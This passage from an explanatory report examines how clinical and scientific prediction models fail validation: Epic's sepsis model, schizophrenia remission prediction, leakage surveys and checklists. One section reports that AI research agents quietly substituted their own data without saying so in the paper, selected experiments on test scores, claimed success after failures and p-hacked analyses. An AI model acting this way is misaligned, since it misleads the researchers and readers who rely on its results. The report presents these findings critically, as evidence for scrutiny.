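The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, can change while patients with the same inputs keep the same risk. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, has a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, yet the model produced 43% more alerts per day. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts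 may have been correct. But nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

The frequency of the outcome, $p(y)$, can differ between places even if neither ill nor healthy patients look any different. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis in 2.2% of hospital visits at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University. Suppose a well-calibrated model from Cleveland puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The overall odds of sepsis are about 3.4 times higher in Oregon, so if nothing else differed, the same patient's odds there would be 0.85, a risk of 46%. The model's probabilities would be far too low in Oregon, although its AUC would not change.

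The relation between inputs and outcome, $p(y \mid x)$, can also change, for instance when two hospitals define the outcome differently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the Epic model's scores for the same patients against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

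Real shifts usually combine these changes, and even AUC depends on which patients a study includes. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits in the study ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and a model can easily distinguish most of these patients from those with sepsis. A hospital that scored only admitted patients would probably get a much lower AUC from the same model.

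### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Hold out cases from the original data, or cross-validate | Whether the model works on new cases from the same source | Other places and later years |
| External validation | Test the finished model on another site, period or population | Whether it works there too | Other sites, and whether using it helps anyone |
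| Prospective testing | Run the finished model on patients as they arrive | Whether it works with the data available at the time | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients or wards get the model | Whether using it changes treatment and outcomes | Hospitals with other patients and routines |

Prospective tests are hard to interpret if doctors can see the alerts. Under a common definition, sepsis requires that doctors have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, it can therefore count as correct partly because of the doctor's response. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, it counts as a false alarm. Hospitals can avoid both problems by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. But a silent test can't show whether the alerts would save lives, which requires a trial.

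### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a form of logistic regression released in 2018, before anyone outside the company had published a validation. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on about 38,500 stays at their hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

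At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it found. It flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the usual tuning and a low threshold better suited to a rapid-response team than to ordinary ward staff. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

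The argument about the threshold is weak because the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and changing it cannot raise the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. The argument based on the 183 patients is stronger. Whether finding one of them is worth 37 other alerts depends on how much work an alert causes and how much earlier treatment helps.

Some of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

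Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three of them and found an average AUC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance could explain. Epic's readmission model came closer to its reported performance, with a pooled AUC of 0.70 against Epic's figure of 0.73. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

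Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and varied which predictions they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they counted only those made before the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating it. The model also had less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, and this was the period when a warning would have been most useful.

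### A better model with many false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems on 227,091 visits, and two other groups tested the new version elsewhere. The figures below use each patient's highest score before sepsis. Dutta and colleagues' figures are for the definition of sepsis used in training.

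| Test | Version | Retrained locally | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | no | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 1 | no | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 2 | yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2026 | 2 | no | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

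The new version performed better at all four health systems, and it kept most of its advantage when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But most alerts were still false, partly because sepsis is uncommon.

In the Tufts study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also question the usual practice of scoring such models once per patient. The model updates its prediction every 15 minutes, so a long stay can produce hundreds of predictions. They therefore repeated the test hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. They argue that using one score per patient overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis typically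 went home within five hours, which left little time for false alarms, and the method ignores false alarms that sepsis patients triggered long before they became ill.

The drop was smaller in the four-system study, where the AUC for individual predictions was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local retraining may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also counted predictions differently.

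### Predicting recovery from schizophrenia

Psychiatrists would like to know before prescribing a drug which patients will improve on it. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), tested how well such predictions carry over between five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,513 patients in total. The trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data, but one enrolled teenagers, another older adults, and a third people in their first episode of illness. The team predicted remission after four weeks from 217 facts about each patient, mainly using the elastic net, a regression that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful predictors towards zero.

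| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance performance outside it, but the high figure, 0.72, comes from testing on the training patients. The score fell to 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial, which reflects ordinary overfitting, and to 0.54 on patients from other trials. Only the last 0.06 of the fall could come from moving to another trial. Even that may be an overestimate, because the team used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 settings and to produce the 0.60.

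Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offered another explanation, that the models had too many useless predictors. They gathered 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same data archive and mixed the patients at random, so that differences between trials could not matter. With 33 predictors, mostly symptom ratings, the elastic net had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random noise lowered it to 0.54, the same as in the original study, and lowered a random forest's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53.

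They then combined five methods, using only the 33 predictors. Balanced accuracy reached 0.63 within the 18 trials and 0.68 on three trials not used in training. When they left out one trial at a time, 16 of the 18 results were within the range expected for a random sample of that size.

This is good evidence that the original failure could have happened without large differences between trials, though it doesn't rule out such differences. The new scores may be somewhat too high, because the team chose the 33 predictors partly for having done well in earlier and preliminary analyses. The models may also have learned little more than that patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to reach it. The team describes the accuracy as far from clinically useful.

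Other results in psychiatry are mixed. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports that models trained on one group of patients with psychosis and tested on another had balanced accuracies of about 64% to 66%, close to their scores within each group. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* cites a model whose accuracy fell from 85% to 73% on an independent sample. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors don't get too excited about because they expect many promising drugs to fail in later phases.

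### What a test at another site settles

Researchers in some fields test their models elsewhere much more often than those in others. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 studies of brain and spine imaging published in 2025 and found external validation in 76%. That figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because "external validation" was one of the review's search terms. Only 21 of the 91 clearly checked calibration on external patients.

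Only one of the nine studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients* (Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues, 2026) had external validation. That study compared five methods, whose AUCs fell from 0.78–0.92 to 0.65–0.75 on the new patients. A random forest scored highest originally but lowest on the new patients.

The reason for the fall is uncertain. The study reported that 93.5% of the original patients had received a blood transfusion during surgery, compared with 3.55% of the new patients. Blum and colleagues suspect that someone accidentally swapped "yes" and "no" in the original data. If the swap happened before training, the model would have learned the effect of transfusion backwards and could have failed on correctly coded patients even if the two populations were identical. Researchers should therefore check the data before attributing a poor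 external result to a difference in population.

A good external result can also mislead if the new site has the same flaw as the old one. Antibiotic orders, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, are a clue at every hospital, so a model that relies on them could score well everywhere without giving any early warning. The COVID-19 models' shortcuts were easier to detect because they failed at new hospitals. One successful test is also weak evidence of how a model will perform at a third site, as the range of AUCs for Epic's second version shows.

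External validation isn't always necessary. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients doesn't need it to work in another city, but it does need to test the model on its own later patients. Chekroud and colleagues call this a limited but pragmatic approach for large mental health providers, and warn that the model may fail elsewhere.

### Testing locally and repeatedly

Local testing matters because a model's performance depends on a hospital's patients, definitions and routines, which no study done elsewhere can fully reproduce. In the four-system study of Epic's second version, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Routines also mattered, because Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't ready.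 At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score, compared with about 10% at Emory.

Dutta and colleagues show how a health system can run such a test. They retrained the model on patients from early 2023, then ran it silently for more than five months in 2024 before deciding whether to show its scores to doctors. They calculated the AUC every week and found no decline.

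Repeated testing is harder for small hospitals. The two smallest in that study had 102 sepsis cases combined in five and a half months. If the model caught 60% of these, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. With one month's cases it would be about 22 points, so a monthly check would detect only a very large drop in performance. Small hospitals can pool their results. They can also track the number of alerts and the mix of patients without needing diagnoses. The jump in alerts during COVID-19 was visible within weeks.

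An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, urged health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate models locally. It warned that hospitals might be unable to evaluate more complex models themselves, in which case developers would have to publish more about how their models perform or share code and data on request.

### From prediction to treatment

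A model can pass all these tests of accuracy and still give harmful advice, because the outcomes it learned from depended on how doctors treated the patients. Suppose a hospital has always given antibiotics at once to infected patients with a high fever and waited for test results in the others. The true death rates are:

| Patients | Antibiotics at once | Antibiotics later | Past practice | Model's prediction |
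|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with high fever | 5% | 15% | at once | 5% |
| 1,000 without | 6% | 8% | later | 8% |

The model's predictions are perfectly calibrated and would remain so at any hospital with the same custom. But if the hospital can treat only half its patients at once and gives priority to those with the highest predicted risk, the patients with fever will have to wait. Deaths among them rise from 50 to 150, while deaths among the others fall from 80 to 60, so total deaths rise from 130 to 210.

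To decide whom to treat first, the hospital needs to know how much each patient would gain from early treatment:

$$\text{benefit}(x) = p(\text{death} \mid x, \text{later}) - p(\text{death} \mid x, \text{at once}).$$

This is 10 percentage points for patients with fever and 2 points for the others. No one can estimate the 10 points from the hospital's records, however many patients they cover, because no patient with fever ever had to wait.

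In this example, the hospital would at least notice the extra deaths, because the model's predictions would stop matching the outcomes. Other errors can stay hidden. Suppose doctors have rarely offered intensive care to very old patients, and a model learns that these patients nearly always die. If doctors trust the model and keep withholding intensive care, the patients will keep dying, and the model will look accurate at every check.

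Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. But even a model trained on trial data that predicted remission perfectly would not identify which patients needed the drug. In the 18 schizophrenia trials, 36.4% of patients who took an antipsychotic and completed four weeks were in remission, compared with 31.1% of those on placebo, so many of the patients who recovered on the drug would probably have recovered without it.

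## Who makes these errors, how often, and why

Most of the studies in the previous sections came under scrutiny because somebody suspected a problem, so they cannot show how common such problems are. Several groups have tried to count these problems across whole literatures.

### What the counts measure

Kapoor and Narayanan keep the broadest count, a running list of papers with leakage, on their project page. They counted 294 papers in 17 fields in their 2023 article. By May 2024 the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, taken from 41 reviews and re-analyses.

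The list shows that leakage occurs in more than one discipline, but it does not measure how common it is. Twenty of the 41 sources state how many papers they examined, and together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. But the list includes only reviews that found errors, in fields that somebody chose to review. The share also varies from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in a review of satellite imaging. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 affected papers, and without it the 55% drops to 48%.

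In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified 310,957 papers since 1980 that used AI in six natural sciences. Dividing 648 by that number gives 0.2%, which is very different from the previous figure but just as meaningless, because nobody has checked most of those papers. The growth from 294 to 648 also doesn't show that errors have become more common, because the total rises whenever somebody publishes another review.

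Reported error rates also depend on what reviewers count. The list records leakage in 16 of the 62 papers in the COVID-19 imaging review by Roberts and colleagues, but the review's preprint rated nearly nine in ten papers at high risk of bias.

A random sample gives a better estimate of how common these errors are. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, searched PubMed for medical prediction studies from 2018 and 2019, screened a random tenth of the 24,814 results and kept 152 studies. They judged 87% of the analyses in these studies (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%) to be at high risk of bias, meaning that the design could easily have distorted the result.

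The reviewers answered about 20 questions on four aspects of each study (its patients, predictors, outcome and analysis), and one poor aspect was enough for a "high" rating overall. The analysis was usually at fault. In 56% of the models, too few patients had the outcome, which generally meant fewer than ten for each candidate predictor. By that rule, the hospital with 100 ill patients could consider only ten predictors. They also found that 41% of the models handled missing data inadequately and 39% assessed overfitting improperly.

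This is a fair estimate for the studies sampled, but few of them used deep learning, because the reviewers excluded models that take images or signals as input. They also excluded studies that used only regression, so the result doesn't show that machine learning is worse than older methods. A high risk of bias is a judgement about a study's design, so it doesn't measure how far a score was inflated or mean that 87% of the findings are wrong.

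Reviews of brain imaging, where deep learning is more common, have reached similar figures. Diagnostic Imaging describes one that covered 555 models for diagnosing psychiatric disorders and rated 83% at high risk of bias. For Parkinson's disease, Dzialas, Doering and colleagues (2024), in *Houston, We Have AI Problem!*, checked 244 studies against five minimal criteria:

1. The study has a separate test set or uses cross-validation.
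2. No test information leaks into training.
3. The model has fewer features than training cases (they did not apply this to deep learning).
4. The study reports performance on test data, without picking favourable results.
5. The study explains how much each feature contributed, so that readers can judge whether the result makes biological sense.

Only 20% met all five. Nearly all had separated their data in some way (95%), but only 49% passed on leakage.

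The 20% figure combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness. About four in ten studies failed the fifth criterion, which doesn't measure whether their scores were correct. Studies often failed on leakage because they didn't report whether each person's data had stayed on one side of the split, and some of them may have split the data properly. The studies with possible leakage had an average accuracy of 87.5%, against 84.6% for the others. This difference, reported as significant in the abstract, was not significant after the team's own correction for multiple comparisons.

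The number of Parkinson's studies rose steeply over the years, but the share that met all five criteria did not increase.

### How quickly the use of AI has grown

Researchers have taken up these methods so quickly that even a constant error rate would produce more flawed papers every year. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) searched the abstracts of about 80 million papers in 20 fields for terms such as "deep neural network". The share of papers with such terms grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%, though this includes papers that only discuss or criticise AI.

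Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tried to separate works that use AI from works that only discuss it. They used a language model to identify the research methods in the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and label each method as AI or not. When they checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the works labelled as using AI did use it. They then compared retraction rates within each field, adjusting for the year, language and type of publication.

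| Domain | Share of works using AI, 2024 | Fields where works using AI have the highest retraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 4 of 17 |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 6 of 10 |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | all except veterinary science |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | all |

The shares in the table are of works that report any research method, and they are probably too low because many abstracts don't mention the method. In a set of about 350,000 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*, the team found AI in 2.1% using the abstracts and 7.6% using the full texts. Growth has been fastest in some fields far from computing. Between 2005 and 2024, the share of works using AI rose 20-fold in medicine and 23-fold in dentistry.

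### Are outsiders to blame?

A common explanation for the errors is that domain researchers use methods they were never trained in. If so, errors should be more frequent in medicine or sociology than in computer science, and retraction rates seem consistent with this. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 works that used AI and 0.44 of every 1,000 that used other methods. In computer science, works that used AI were retracted no more often than other works. Castro-Torres and colleagues see a divide between fields that develop AI methods and fields that mainly use them.

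Retraction is far too rare to be a good proxy for the errors this report covers, though. The rate is 0.92 per 1,000, while reviewers who look for leakage often find it in a large share of papers. Nearly all flawed papers therefore stay in the literature, and the few that journals retract may not be typical. Many are retracted for fraud, plagiarism or faked peer review rather than honest mistakes in splitting data.

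Journals can also be slow to act on reported problems. *Nature* declined to correct the aftershock paper. Destefanis and colleagues, who audited research on predicting software defects, found two papers full of phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs". Such phrases typically come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and disguise copied text by translating it back and forth. The auditors recommended retraction to the authors, editors and publishers, without success. Both papers were in computer science, so a low retraction rate in that field doesn't prove that the work is sound.

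Works using AI also attract more citations, and with them more scrutiny. The gap in retractions remained when Castro-Torres and colleagues looked only at works cited at least once, so attention probably doesn't explain all of it, but one citation is a very low threshold. Finally, they sorted works by subject rather than by the authors' fields, so a paper on detecting tumours counts as health science even if every author is a computer scientist.

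There is better evidence that domain researchers lack training. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024) describes a study in which Jian Gao and Dashun Wang searched 4.2 million English-language university syllabuses for references to AI papers. They compared the results with an estimate of how much each discipline could benefit from AI, based on the overlap between the tasks its researchers do and the tasks AI can do. Teaching kept pace with the potential benefit only in computer science, mathematics and engineering. Syllabuses are a rough measure of skill, since many researchers learn these methods from colleagues or online. The study also didn't measure errors, so lack of training remains only a plausible cause of them.

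### Errors in computer science

Computer scientists often make these mistakes too, which suggests that a lack of training in machine learning is not the main cause. Kapoor and Narayanan's list includes a 2022 review by Arp and colleagues that found leakage or related pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers on computer security. Other reviews on the list found such problems in 3 of 9 papers on managing IT systems and 11 of 58 on software engineering. These shares, from 19% to 73%, are well within the range for other fields. Narayanan, a computer scientist, reports several such failures in his own applied work and expects more. Computer scientists also neglect baselines, as the re-evaluation of recommendation systems showed.

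The software-defect audit is the most detailed check of computer scientists' own work. Destefanis and colleagues drew a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023, and checked each for nine kinds of issue. They found 427 issues, and only one paper had none. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the nine kinds include a missing link to the code and a final version behind a paywall, neither of which affects a score.

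More seriously, in 24 of the 101 papers the researchers had not tested their models on separate data, and in another 7 the auditors couldn't tell. Only about 5% of the Parkinson's studies failed the equivalent criterion. The comparison is loose because the two reviews applied different rules, but one would expect the opposite result if outsiders were the problem.

The audited papers also had trouble with ordinary statistics. Of the 46 that used significance tests, 18 made no correction for running many of them. The median number of tests was 24. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be

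$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

Computer scientists who work in another field can make another kind of mistake, because they may not know how the data were produced. Computer scientists had assembled the COVID-19 images in which sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. A paediatrician would have noticed at once that many COVID-19 papers compared adults with small children.

Dzialas and colleagues describe a subtler problem in studies that used a scan of the brain's dopamine system to tell Parkinson's patients from healthy people. These studies had an average accuracy of 97.4%, higher than with any other kind of data. But 15 of the 17 took their data from one large public project that uses the scan's result when deciding whom to admit to each group, so the models were largely recovering the admission rule. The other two studies used patients diagnosed from their symptoms and still reported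 96% and 100%, so the scan may be very informative anyway. More than half of all the Parkinson's studies distinguished patients from healthy people, often when the patients already had obvious symptoms, although neurologists have more trouble telling Parkinson's from similar disorders.

This evidence doesn't show whether researchers outside computer science make more errors than those inside it. To find out, reviewers would have to apply the same criteria to papers by both groups on similar problems. The existing evidence fits better with the groups being prone to different errors. For example, training in machine learning helps researchers see why they shouldn't select features on the full dataset, while neurologists are trained in ways that help them ask how a patient got into the dataset.

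### Teaching and tools

*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) points out that researchers have known for over a decade how to prevent the most common kinds of leakage. The difficulty is getting that knowledge to the people who need it, and the syllabus study suggests that most disciplines don't teach enough of it. Many domain researchers therefore still rely on habits from classical regression. But better courses would not be enough, because many computer scientists skip steps that their own textbooks recommend.

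Software has also made it easier for beginners to train neural networks. This once took a good deal of programming, and someone who could do it had probably heard of a test set. Now it takes a few lines of code, or none with some tools. The user uploads a folder of labelled images and gets back a model and its accuracy. The tool may split the data and score the model correctly, but it has no record that three of the images come from one patient, or that the nurses used a portable machine for the sickest patients. The reported accuracy can then be too high even though the user has made no visible mistake.

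### When an AI agent writes the analysis

Many researchers now hand the analysis to a coding agent, a language model that writes programs, runs them and revises them until it has a result. An agent could in principle prevent many of the errors above by applying the standard advice. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents avoid some of these errors but introduce others.

Coding agents learn faults from existing code. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in programs written by two automated systems, AIDE and CatDB, and attributes it to code from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The researchers found three examples from each system in what they call a superficial check, so the evidence doesn't show how often this happens. But the explanation is plausible, and such code does more harm in science than in a contest, because scientists have no organiser with a hidden test set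 to reveal the problem.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the language models could not have been trained on the data. To detect whether the systems used the test set improperly, they flipped 20% or 30% of its labels at random. A model developed without access to those labels can't be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively, however well it has learned the rule, so a clearly higher score would reveal that the test set had been used.

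Neither system used the test data during training, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or with data they had generated, and did not mention this in the paper. Both also used test scores to help choose which experiments to report, favouring those that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were poor. Selecting on test data is a familiar error, but here the software makes it, so every user would inherit it.

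Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe problems that arise when an agent gets stuck. They set up four machine-learning projects using models from 2025, and three failed. In one, training stopped after 1% of the steps, so the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. Agents also declared success after obvious failures, and the researchers had to tone down the claims in the drafts. The fourth project led to a paper that passed human and AI review at a conference for AI-written research.

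Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones, but the newer evidence is mixed. *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026) examined p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and keeping the one with the most favourable result. It reran the agent on many random subsets of the data to see how often the agent picked an analysis because it happened to look good on that subset. Frontier agents refused to p-hack in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of analyses in another. Researchers therefore can't assume that an agent that was careful on one project will be careful on the next.

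AI agents can fail to reproduce published results even when they make no mistakes. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 20 papers and failed on 420 individual claims. The researchers traced 251 of these failures (60%) to data that were unavailable or had changed, and 48 (11%) to mistakes by the agent, mostly departures from the published method or the wrong choice of participants.

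*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found something similar when agents repeated a social-science study. The persistent errors came mainly from choices that the original paper and its supplement did not mention, such as how to treat the income value 999,996, which meant the person had not answered. Agents had to guess, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs. The original researchers' code showed how to treat such values, but someone starting a new study with an agent has no such code to consult, and the agent will still produce a finished analysis if it guesses wrong about a column.

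The larger concern, raised in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), is that AI agents can produce publishable claims from observational data faster than scientists can verify them. Agents do well at programming partly because they can run a program and see whether it works. An agent that analyses patient records can check that its code runs, but it can't carry out the experiment that would show whether its conclusion is true.

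### Reviewers who cannot see the problem

Peer review could stop many of these papers, but reviewers may lack the skills, information or time. Dzialas and colleagues found a slightly higher share of sound studies in journals with higher impact factors, but the share was low everywhere. They suggest that journals ask each reviewer whether an additional AI expert should review the paper. They acknowledge that applying even their five minimal criteria takes considerable expertise.

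The need for such experts may be growing. Duede and colleagues compared the wording of abstracts and found that, as AI spreads through a field, the field's AI papers become more like computer science papers and less like its other papers. An editor who picks reviewers from the rest of the field may then get people who know the disease or the ecosystem well but can't follow the methods.

Skill is not enough to find an error that only the code reveals, as in the civil war papers. Luo and colleagues tested this by having a language model look for flaws in AI-written research. With only the paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as chance. With the code and a log of the whole process, it classified 74% correctly. Many human reviewers also have only the paper. In the software-defect audit, only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code.

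Some papers seem to have had hardly any review. In the two papers with "novel insects" and similar phrases, the nonsense begins on the first page, and other researchers have cited both.

### Rewards for using AI

Researchers have a career incentive to use AI whether or not they can use it well. Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and become leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. The study excluded computer science and mathematics, so the figures mostly describe domain researchers.

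These are correlations, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Well-funded groups may both publish more and adopt new methods sooner. The study could also recognise AI users only by their papers, so scientists who published more were more likely to be counted as users. If one paper in 100 used AI, purely at random, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 5% chance of having used it at least once, and a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, still found an advantage, and concluded that AI itself contributes. That comparison weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since careers that begin alike can diverge for many reasons.

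The cause of errors may not matter much to how they spread. A young researcher who sees that colleagues with AI papers get cited and promoted has a reason to write one, and neither reward depends on whether the result holds up. For example, researchers cited the since-retracted paper on suicidal thoughts hundreds of times.

The effect of rewarding quantity is especially clear where data are free and the analysis is easy to automate. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes health data on thousands of Americans. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak and colleagues, 2025) looked for papers that link a single factor in the survey to a single health condition. It found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in 2024 by early October. This approach is bound to produce false findings, because someone who tests 200 unrelated pairs at the usual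 5% level can expect about ten statistically significant results, each enough for a paper. Most of this work uses ordinary regression, so deep learning is not the cause, but an AI agent that can write the analysis and the manuscript makes such papers even easier to produce.

### Do mixed teams help?

If computer scientists and domain researchers tend to make different errors, working together should help. Dzialas and colleagues recommend that clinicians choose the questions and engineers make sure the methods are sound. According to Kellogg Insight, AI papers that domain researchers write with computer scientists are increasing faster than those they write alone.

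Abbonato, Bianchini and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Research in Artificial Intelligence*, studied how mixed teams fared during the pandemic, using about 15,000 papers on AI and COVID-19. They identified AI researchers from each author's earlier publications. After adjusting for the authors' past impact, the topic and other factors, they found that having an AI researcher on the team made no clear difference to citations. Teams with a highly cited AI researcher received about 60% more citations, while teams whose members had published mostly on AI received fewer. The variety of journals a paper cited was more consistently associated with success.

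Citations and online mentions measure how many people noticed a paper, not whether its findings are valid. During the pandemic, many people noticed COVID-19 detectors that did not work. DeGrave and colleagues tested their X-ray models at other hospitals. A good collaborator who insists on such a test might even make a paper less visible, because a team that skips it has a much more exciting result to announce.

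The study also found that teams working on medical imaging had markedly more AI expertise than teams working on treatments or prognosis. Yet Roberts and colleagues found no clinically useful model in medical imaging. AI expertise evidently did not prevent the shortcuts in those papers, many of which came from choosing patients carelessly. Neither study compared errors between mixed and unmixed teams, so it is unknown whether clinicians on the same teams could have prevented these shortcuts. The 244 Parkinson's studies would be a good first sample for such a comparison, since reviewers have already scored each one for errors and would only need to add who wrote it.

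## Checklists and reporting standards

Researchers with and without training in machine learning make these errors, and reviewers often lack the information to spot them. Many groups have therefore written checklists for carrying out, reporting or judging a study. Kapoor and colleagues count more than 500 checklists for health research in the EQUATOR network's collection, though only a few concern machine learning.

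### Four kinds of instrument

People use "checklist" for tools with different purposes. Suppose the hospital team is about to split its data at random by scan instead of by patient. If it reads a practice guide first, it learns to keep each patient's scans together. If it follows a reporting guideline, it states in the paper how it divided the data. A reviewer uses a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether that division could have inflated the score. A documentation template is a form the team attaches to the paper, here to explain why no patient's scans are in both the training and test sets.

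A team that reports splitting its data by scan has satisfied the reporting guideline, but its score is still invalid. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, present the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models and warn that it is not a tool for appraising quality. Researchers still confuse reporting guidelines with appraisal tools. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, labels the risk-of-bias tool PROBAST+AI a reporting guideline. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* lists the reporting guidelines CLAIM and CONSORT-AI as appraisal tools. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* criticises CLAIM for having no risk-of-bias score, although measuring bias is not its purpose.

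Reviewers can reasonably use a reporting guideline to filter papers before assessing them. Roberts and colleagues did this with CLAIM for the COVID-19 papers, since nobody can judge a study that leaves out the necessary details.

### The model info sheet

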